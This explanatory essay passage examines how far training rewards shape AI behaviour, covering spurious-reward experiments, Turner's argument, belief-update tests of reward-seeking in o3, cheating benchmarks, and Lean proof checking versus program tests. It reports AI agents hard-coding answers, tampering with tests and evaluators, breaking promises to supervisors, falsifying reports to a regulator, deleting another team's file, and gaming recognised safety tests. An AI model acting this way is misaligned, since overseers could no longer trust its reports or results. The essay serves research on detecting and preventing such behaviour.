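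The improvement has two causes. The first is that offline algorithms are deliberately pessimistic, meaning they assign a low value to any action whose consequences the data doesn't cover. This keeps the system close to situations in the data, a tendency the researchers call a *survival instinct*. The second is that people rarely record behaviour at random. For example, they stop a recording when the robot falls, so the long recordings mostly show good behaviour.

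Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1. Recordings that touched the lava stopped early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. If all the rewards are set to zero, a path into the lava still leads to a point where the record ends, and the algorithm assigns a pessimistic value to whatever comes next. A path to the key stays within the record, so the algorithm chooses it even though the key is worth nothing. Random and reversed rewards led to the same path, while an agent that only imitated the recorded moves failed.

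A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm maximises the recorded reward while staying within the data. If every way of staying within the data is nearly as good as the best possible behaviour, the choice of reward makes little difference to performance. The proof also requires the data to include the situations and actions that the best behaviour would involve.

The effect disappears when these conditions fail. A more varied record gives the system more ways to stay within the data, including bad ones, so a wrong reward does more harm. If the record is biased towards bad behaviour, even the correct reward may not produce good results. A system that learns by trial and error doesn't have to stay within recorded data, so a wrong reward can lead it to any kind of behaviour.

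### When the outcome is already settled

These results support a limited version of the claim that data and surroundings decide the outcome. The choice of objective matters little if earlier training or the available data have left only behaviours that are about equally good, or if almost any further training will bring out the same habit.

The same experiments count against the general claim. The OLMo copy from the end of pretraining reached an average of 82% with correct rewards and about 7% with random ones. Both runs had the same starting point and the same kind of problems, so only the reward could have made the difference. Whether the reward matters can change during a single model's development, and a result from one stage is weak evidence about another.

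When the training data determine the outcome, they may reflect a goal that people chose earlier. Someone who stops recording whenever a robot falls has marked falling as bad, much as a negative reward would. OLMo's developers chose task-focused data for the model's later training because they wanted it to do well on such tasks. A useless reward at the last stage can then look harmless because people had already expressed the goal through their choice of data.

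### Controls that would reveal an irrelevant reward

A developer who sees a score rise after training can't tell from the rise alone whether the reward caused it. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training a further copy of the model on random or otherwise meaningless rewards. For the Qwen model on MATH-500, that control reduces the gain due to correct rewards from 29.1 points to 7.7. Li and colleagues suggest the same check for offline learning, where the score under wrong rewards also measures how much the data help. Several other controls guard against the problems described above:

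- Train models from different families. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.
- Test on problems written after the model's training data ended, or on newly generated ones, and check whether the model can complete the old problems from their opening words.
- Reward the format of an answer alone, to see how much of the gain comes from presentation.
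- Compare the trained model with the original under its best prompt. Wu's team found that much of the Qwen model's apparent gain disappeared when they removed a chat template that had lowered its starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise argue that training should at least beat ordinary prompting, which costs nothing.
- Repeat each run several times and report the average, since random rewards can produce one excellent run and several poor ones.

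The random-reward copy also needs to be compared with the untrained model. If random rewards damage a model, as they did in Clay's experiments with broad prompts, a useless reward will still look better than a random one.

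## Whether trained models pursue the objective they were trained on

Random rewards seem to have improved some models by strengthening approaches those models already had. According to an older argument, good rewards work in much the same way, and a model need not end up pursuing its reward at all. If so, designers could worry less about whether an objective is safe to maximise, because the trained model wouldn't pursue it.

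### Turner's argument

The AI researcher Alex Turner made this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He starts with someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Nearly all of these concern friends, shops and food, so the person becomes more inclined to seek those things. Someone who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might instead become more inclined to seek reward.

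Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot may later work out what the button does, but training has so far strengthened only its routines for handling rubbish, so it has no motive to seize the button. It even has a motive to leave the button alone, because rewarding itself for pressing it would train it to press buttons, and it would end up putting away less rubbish.

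The essay answers two objections. The first is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably arrive at the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner replies that the proofs rely on conditions that real agents don't meet, since an agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for models that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce models that want reward. But evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and few people make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the target is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks reward.

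Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and instead consider which routines each reward will strengthen. For example, a robot that maximised the amount of rubbish it put in bins would empty the bins and fill them again. The same reward could produce a robot that tidies up and stops, if it never tried emptying the bins during training.

### A bad reward still shapes what a model learns

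If a robot tips out a bin during training and earns more reward for refilling it, the reward makes it more likely to do the same again. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with loopholes, including a flawed proxy and a chance to tamper with the reward. Models trained on these games often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

A reader's comment on *Physics of RL*, an essay about how reward-seeking might emerge, gives another example, an agent built to improve a user's health and rewarded according to the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The agent might seize control of its own reward signal, force the user to exercise for ever, or suggest suitable routines and offer encouragement. Only the first outcome involves a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. In the second, the agent doesn't pursue the reward itself, but training on the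 flawed formula has still given it a harmful aim.

The comparison with evolution also supports this reply. People don't try to maximise their number of descendants, but evolution gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which food manufacturers now exploit.

On Turner's argument, the designer still has to choose a reward that scores behaviour correctly, but only the behaviour that occurs in training, rather than everything a perfect maximiser might do. More capable models will probably try a wider range of behaviour in training, which makes this harder.

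### Did the reward hacking of 2025 refute Turner?

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test results directly into their code. Some people took this as proof that models try to maximise reward, which Turner disputes in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He argues that "reward hacking" has two meanings. One is *specification gaming*, in which a model satisfies the task as specified in an unintended way. The other is pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, which was the subject of his earlier essay. He regards nearly all the observed cases as specification gaming. He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards changing its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

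Several people who replied thought the distinction mattered less than Turner suggested. One argued that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to aim to "solve the task", but in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. Another pointed out that a released model usually has no reward signal to seize, so the two kinds of model may behave alike. A third replied that the difference affects safety plans, because if models sought reward, developers would have less reason to fear that training had given the models some other aim, and more reason to protect the reward function against tampering.

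*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, training reinforces bad behaviour because a flawed reward function scores it highly. In the second, a model cheats on a task someone gives it in a prompt. The two often occur together, but a model might cheat on a user's task even if its training never rewarded cheating, so correcting the training reward would not necessarily stop it.

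Turner also withdrew part of his original argument, which assumed that an agent would acquire other aims before it learned about reward. Language models learn about reward and reinforcement learning from text before they undergo reinforcement learning, so thoughts about reward can occur early in that stage and training can strengthen them. He now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he thought in 2022, but he still predicts that they won't arise unless someone sets out to create them.

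The evidence from 2025 doesn't refute Turner's narrow claim, but the claim doesn't settle how much a model's behaviour depends on what it predicts will score well. Turner wrote that nobody knew how to test this reliably. The same action can have different motives, and even written reasoning such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" is ambiguous.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

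In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related risks, published such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition is broader than Turner's because it includes models that seek a high score for some other purpose, such as avoiding retraining, and models that would never tamper with the reward signal.

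A model that pursues a high score and one that pursues its developers' intent will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers had to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what is intended. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable, because a model may treat the statement as false or recognise that it is being tested. For example, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated one conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

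Højmark's team therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training, in four steps:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite. For example, the grader might reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops.
2. A language model turned the description of each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents covered what the parties preferred and left out how AI models behaved, so that a model could not simply copy the behaviour.
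3. The researchers trained one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each produced the feature in question.

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both the grader and users would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed users instead would have a negative gap.

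The documents must give the two parties opposing preferences, or the model could assume that one party shares the other's. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support European law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions might assume that users like them too, and write them to help the users.

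*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes two checks on the method. First, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party each time. Second, they tested models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to reward-hack. The hacking version of gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original. A hacking version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 changed much less, but Redwood thought this model had learned to hack less thoroughly.

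### Results from different stages of o3's training

The researchers tested versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across fourteen sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the gap changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later versions simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened every gap.

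In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task completed.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
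|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the early version, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the model believed the grader rewarded completion. In the late version, they were nearly 70 times as high. The difference also widened in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed completion earned the reward. It may therefore have already expected completion to be rewarded, and changed its behaviour only after reading documents to the contrary. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents' repeated discussion of honesty made the model more honest in general, so comparing the two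 copies is more informative than comparing either with the original.

The results come from a single training run and describe versions of o3 that OpenAI had not yet given safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaved. The researchers limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, and acknowledge that an unnoticed difference between the documents could have favoured one party.

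*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to a different model, the open model Olmo 3, before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not reproduce the finding. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, for the effect to develop. Models also differ in how readily they apply learned hacking to new exploits. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, OpenAI's open models did this much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. The evidence therefore shows that reward-seeking can grow during training, but not that it always does.

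The method also doesn't show why a model pursues a high score. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* notes that some people read o3's reasoning from late in this kind of training and concluded that the model was pursuing only reward on the current task, which they found less worrying. The essay's own view of the motive is that "we can't tell what it is". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that would lead a model to do well in training, each with its own risks.

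### The same reward with different instructions

What a model learns from a reward also depends on what the rewarded behaviour means in context. Højmark and colleagues summarise a November 2025 Anthropic study of models that learned to reward-hack during training, along with similar work. They report that models trained on open reward hacking also misbehaved more in response to prompts unlike those in training. They attribute this to the models coming to treat the grader's approval as a separate aim from doing the task properly.

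In its study, Anthropic also tried *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the hack is permitted. The grader still gives the same reward for the same answer, but the model misbehaves less in other ways. A likely reason is that the model no longer learns that breaking rules is rewarded, because the hack breaks no rule. The remedy is only partial, and researchers later found that it can still have unwanted effects on behaviour elsewhere.

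Here the reward stays fixed while the instructions change, which is the reverse of a swap experiment. The result shows that the reward function alone doesn't determine what a model learns, which supports a moderate version of the claim that trained systems don't pursue their training objective. But the misbehaviour began with a reward for hacking, and a grader that detected the hack would not have reinforced it.

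Text from earlier in training can have a similar influence. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models at Anthropic on texts that discussed Claude's tendency to reward-hack but contained no examples of it. Reward hacking became more or less common depending on what the texts said. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

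### What makes a behaviour spread

Turner's idea of strengthened routines has since become more quantitative. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) calls such a routine a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside the model that influences its actions. These patterns compete, and training gives more influence to those that earn more reward.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation for this competition, inspired by population genetics. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share *π* of a model's answers, and those answers score *g* standard deviations higher than the alternatives. With *L* as the log-odds of the behaviour, log(*π*/(1 − *π*)), its rate of change is roughly

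d*L*/d*t* = 2*κηg* *π*(1 − *π*),

where *κη* is a constant that describes how fast a given training method changes the model. The researchers estimated the constant from one training run and compared the equation's predictions with what happened across different behaviours. Using both the starting frequency and the reward advantage gave better predictions than using the starting frequency alone.

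The reward function enters the equation through *g*, and earlier training enters through the starting value of *π*. If *g* is constant, doubling the reward advantage halves the time a behaviour needs to reach half of all answers. A behaviour that starts at 1% of answers takes about eight times as long to get there as one that starts at 10%, and a behaviour that starts at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long. A rare behaviour may therefore hardly spread in a short training run, even if the reward favours it, but spread quickly later in a longer run.

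This helps explain why people disagree about how much reinforcement learning matters. The Beam report notes that recent industry reports found most safety-related behaviour already in place before reinforcement learning began. Its own data also show that the starting model is informative, but that the frequency of a behaviour can still change dramatically afterwards.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

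In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

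Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers in training, split evenly across the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn reward if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 chances if there are 1,000 kinds. A habit of working out what the grader will reward could succeed on all 10,000 answers in both cases, so its advantage over narrow tricks grows as the tasks become more varied. Turner raised this possibility in 2022, writing that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward from many directions at once.

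*Physics of RL* explores its hypothesis in a simple mathematical model. Each answer either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and the model gets better at whichever approach it uses more. What it learns on one task carries over partly to similar ones. In simulations, reward-seeking took over when the tasks were varied enough, and it needed more variety if it started out rarer. This result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as direct skills do. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, for example that getting better at a task directly doesn't improve answers that involve reasoning about reward. One reader objected that reward-seeking would add little if it only drew on skills the model already had for each task.

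Task variety alone can't explain why reward-seeking spreads, because doing what the user intends also works across many tasks. If the grader always rewarded exactly what the user intended, both habits would receive about the same reward, and neither would have an advantage in the Beam equation. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when the grader rewards something unintended, or when thinking about the grader helps the model understand an unclear task. The accuracy of the reward therefore affects both how much reward-seeking spreads and what a reward-seeking model does.

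The usual remedy when a model learns the wrong aim is to vary the training tasks more. An agent that has learned to run right instead of fetching the coin, for example, will start to fail if designers move the coin around. This doesn't work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards does well however varied the tasks are. Training would have something to correct only if the model guessed wrong or a grader penalised reward-seeking directly.

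### The objective matters more to a reward-seeking model

A trained model may not be motivated by the objective it was trained on. Many models probably act on habits that earned reward in the past, without thinking about reward. But the choice of objective still affects behaviour, because the reward determines which habits training reinforces. Changing the objective leaves behaviour much the same only when both objectives favour the same habits, or when training is too short for the difference to show.

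The claim also becomes less true of motives as reward-seeking grows. When a model acts on habit, a flaw in the grader affects it only if some answer in training happened to exploit that flaw. A reward-seeking model can exploit a flaw it has only read about or guessed. In the promise test, the two copies of late o3 had the same rewards but had read different documents about the grader, and one broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other. Reward-seeking models are also closer to the agents that maximise a fixed score in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's catastrophe theorem.

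However, a reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about the objective, which may be wrong. If developers replace one grader with another and the model doesn't notice, its behaviour will stay the same until further training reveals the difference. After release there may be no grader at all, and the model's behaviour may then depend on whether it believes someone is still scoring it and what it believes they want.

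Swap experiments become harder to interpret for the same reason. Suppose developers train two copies of a model on different rewards and both become reward-seeking. If both copies recognise a safety test, each may give the answers it expects the test to reward, and their scores will match. The developers could conclude that the choice of reward made no difference, even though the copies would behave differently in work that neither recognised as a test.

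## Proof checkers and program tests as training objectives

A model that pursues a high score does little harm if its grader gives high scores only to good work. In 2026, proof checkers came closer to meeting this condition than program tests did. AI systems searched for proofs on an enormous scale and the results held up, while coding agents kept finding ways to pass tests without doing the task. Developers use both kinds of grader to reward models in training and to filter finished work. Both are software that gives a yes or no answer, takes little computation to run, and can't be swayed by flattery.

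### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. An author first writes a statement, such as "for every whole number *n*, *n* + *n* is twice some whole number." A person or an AI system then supplies a proof. In this example, the proof gives *n* itself as the number being doubled and shows that *n* + *n* = 2*n*. Lean turns the proof into a *proof term*, a complete record of the logical steps. A small program called the *kernel* checks this record and accepts it only if every step follows the rules of Lean's logic.

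Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, explain that Lean uses a small trusted kernel to check untrusted proof terms. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a model trying to cheat. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, points out that people who doubt the kernel can export a proof and check it independently.

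The kernel can still contain mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, notes that Lean has had a *soundness bug*, a flaw in the logical checking itself, and could have more. Lean also lets authors add assumptions without proving them, so a reader has to check which assumptions a proof uses, which Lean can list.

### How much search a checker can withstand

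Suppose each attempt at a problem has a chance *p* of being right and a chance *q* of being wrong but passing the checker anyway. If a system keeps trying until an attempt passes, its final answer is right with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*). A checker that accepts no wrong answers is valuable because it makes *q* zero, so the final answer is always right. The table gives this probability for two checkers.

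| Chance that one attempt is right | No wrong attempt passes | One attempt in 1,000 is wrong but passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.1% |

A flaw in a checker that hardly matters on easy problems ruins the results on hard ones, because wrong answers that pass far outnumber right ones. With a perfect checker, more search can only help. If one attempt in a million succeeds, three million independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing a proof. The claim that every proxy fails under enough optimisation therefore doesn't hold for proof checking, as long as the goal is a correct proof of a given statement.

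In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), this was the last item on a list of 100 theorems that had served as a benchmark for twenty years. The code ran to 13 million lines, too many for anyone to check by reading, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it. The code compiled on a machine that Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

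Lean can also filter proofs after the search. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI says a version of its Astra model solved ten open problems. The model put each argument into Lean only afterwards, so these results show what the model could do, but not what happens when the search itself aims for proofs that Lean accepts.

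Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model's most common answer to each question served as the answer key in training, but only if it passed a Lean proof check. Three models trained this way did about as well as when they were trained with the true answers. One averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 with the true answers.

About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. The company later withdrew three of them because of a sign error, and Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean helps prevent errors, because three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

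### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof that the kernel accepts establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The claim is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

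That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be trivially true because no *n* meets both conditions. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal problems that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements covered no cases, and others were impossible to prove.

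Reading the statement takes much less work than reading the proof, but it can still take a lot. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, the library that human experts check. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those lines carefully.

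He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. The likely reason is that a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably make the classification false, so it could not be proved. The proof is therefore evidence against mistakes like the one with zero, but not against the statement being too easy.

Lean users do catch some errors by reading. In a January 2026 discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), they considered a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Tomas Skrivan looked at the formal statement of the problem that the solution reportedly used and thought that statement was wrong. He remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated.

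A paper may also prove more than its Lean code does. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean has not checked the conjecture. According to Xena, OpenAI never said otherwise.

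The same difference appeared in December, when OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere has the standard sphere's smooth structure, so one exception would refute it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof of one exception, while the accompanying papers conclude that there are infinitely many.

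### Code that passes its tests without working

A program test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [9, 4, 7], [5, 2] and [3]. This function passes all three:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    return numbers[0]
```

Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the largest number in a list, and its program passes three tests by returning the first number, which happens to be the largest in each. A fourth test with the list [1, 8, 2] would expose the fault, but the model could then add a line that returns 8 whenever the program receives exactly that list. Programmers call this *hard-coding*. More tests make hard-coding more laborious but don't rule it out. There are about 10⁹⁶ different lists of ten ordinary 32-bit whole numbers,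 so even a million tests would leave nearly all of them unchecked.

In Lean, the author could instead state that for every non-empty list, the result is in the list and no number in the list is greater. Nobody can prove this of the function above. The author has to include both conditions. Without the first, a function that sums a list of natural numbers would qualify, because the sum is at least as large as each number in it.

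Published test sets have gaps of this kind. Gupta and Joshi report that models' measured success on HumanEval, a well-known set of short programming problems, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers used eighty times as many tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in existing software, an automated attacker searched for incorrect fixes that the tests would accept. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and repeated attempts raised this to 28.5%.

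Tests can also reject correct work. When a language model wrote new tests to cover cases the existing tests missed, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct repair. Programs that check mathematical answers against a key also err mostly by rejecting correct answers, such as 0.5 when the key lists 1/2. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

An agent that can edit files can also change the tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the answers or alter the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both did such things openly. The researchers tried to catch this with hidden tests, a language model as judge, and software that detects edits to the test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and hidden tests added little.

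### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of AI models. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

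| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1 each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6 |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6 to 44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8 |

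The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the leading models could easily change order, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than gaming program tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using.

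These rates show that agents facing the same flawed checks can behave very differently, but they don't measure how good each model's training rewards were, because developers differ in much else. The UK's AI Security Institute found a narrower range in July, when it set five models cybersecurity tasks that ended with finding a hidden string of characters. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, as well as on the model's abilities.

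A low rate of cheating may not last when tasks get harder. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. The bottom row of the earlier calculation shows the same situation, where right answers are so rare that most answers that pass are wrong.

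Instructions and teammates can also affect how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although they rarely did so when working alone. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that agents sometimes cheat despite explicit instructions not to.

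### Random and systematic errors

Every practical test makes some mistakes, and the ones that matter most for training are those a model can learn to exploit. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly and uses the word "python" in 2% of both its right and its wrong answers. One checker accepts 2% of wrong answers at random. Another accepts every wrong answer that contains "python". At the start of training, both checkers make mistakes at the same rate.

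Under the first checker, nothing the model writes changes the chance that a wrong answer passes, so training still favours correct answers almost as strongly as before. Under the second, an answer with the word always earns the reward, while other answers earn it half the time. Training makes the word more common, so the checker makes more mistakes. Once every answer contains the word, all answers get the same reward and training no longer favours correct ones.

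The arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi review followed this pattern. After training with an accurate checker, the model answered 85.6% of problems correctly. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the checker also accepted anything containing "python", and at 64.3% when it accepted answers beginning with "Certainly". The model did not learn to exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small. The loss of accuracy depended on how often the model used the trigger at first and how much reward this earned.

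Random errors are much less harmful. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. The formula for the surviving signal gives 1 − 0.4 − 0.4, or a fifth of its original strength, so the model learns at a fifth of the speed but can still reach nearly the same accuracy. With half the rewards reversed, no signal was left and the model learned nothing. Random rewards have improved some Qwen models, but because of their earlier training.

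Random errors can still do lasting harm. A Llama model's performance collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although the formula predicts only slower learning. When training is limited, slower learning can also leave a model permanently worse. Wrongly accepting bad work does more harm than wrongly rejecting good work. In a programming experiment where the surviving signal was 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 for an accurate checker.

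Some errors follow a pattern that the model can't exploit. Faulty tests in MBPP, another set of short programming problems, inflated the training score by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on problems outside training. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps. A weak test therefore doesn't always teach a model to cheat, and may only reward a few wrong programs that happen to pass in ways that don't carry over to other problems.

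The worst results come from checkers that the model can alter. When the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code, its first attempts failed and it went back to trying to solve the problems. Later attempts succeeded, and it ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems. In a similar experiment, only two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests when their earlier training had not included examples of tampering.

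### Why proof checking tracks its goal better

Proof checking has an advantage over testing partly because a proof covers every case, and this applies to programs as well as mathematics. In early 2026, a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean. The translation passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input, as de Moura describes.

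A proof that a program is correct shows only that it meets the stated definition of "correct". For a compression program, the obvious definition is that unpacking a packed file returns the original, which is also true of a program that leaves every file unchanged. Requiring every file to shrink doesn't fix this, because no program can shrink all files and still recover them exactly. A useful requirement would have to describe the kinds of file people have and how much smaller they should become, and that is easier to measure on examples than to prove.

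Proof checking also gives the system less influence over its own grade. Usually someone else sets the statement to be proved, and the kernel runs where the prover can't change it. Tests, however, often sit in the same folder as the code an agent is editing. Protecting them, for example by moving them out of reach, is the closest thing here to a swap experiment, because the task stays the same and only the grader changes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple protections of this kind cut cheating by 87.7% without reducing task success. Another project that Gupta and Joshi cite repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for a total of $3.60.

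Lean loses some of this advantage if software writes the statement as well as the proof. In one system that translated ordinary answers into Lean before proving them, only 84.5% of the accepted answers were right. The kernel checked the other proofs correctly, but their statements did not match the questions. If developers used such a system to reward a model during training and let the model influence the translation, the model could learn to produce statements that are easy to prove.

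The third advantage is that the goal is narrow. Lean's rules can completely express what makes a proof correct. Users of software want it to be correct, fast, secure and easy for the next programmer to understand, and no single statement captures all of that. Mathematics also has goals beyond correct proofs. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that theorems and proofs are the residue of mathematical work and that its real product is human understanding. A proof of 13 million lines can settle a question without helping anyone understand the answer.

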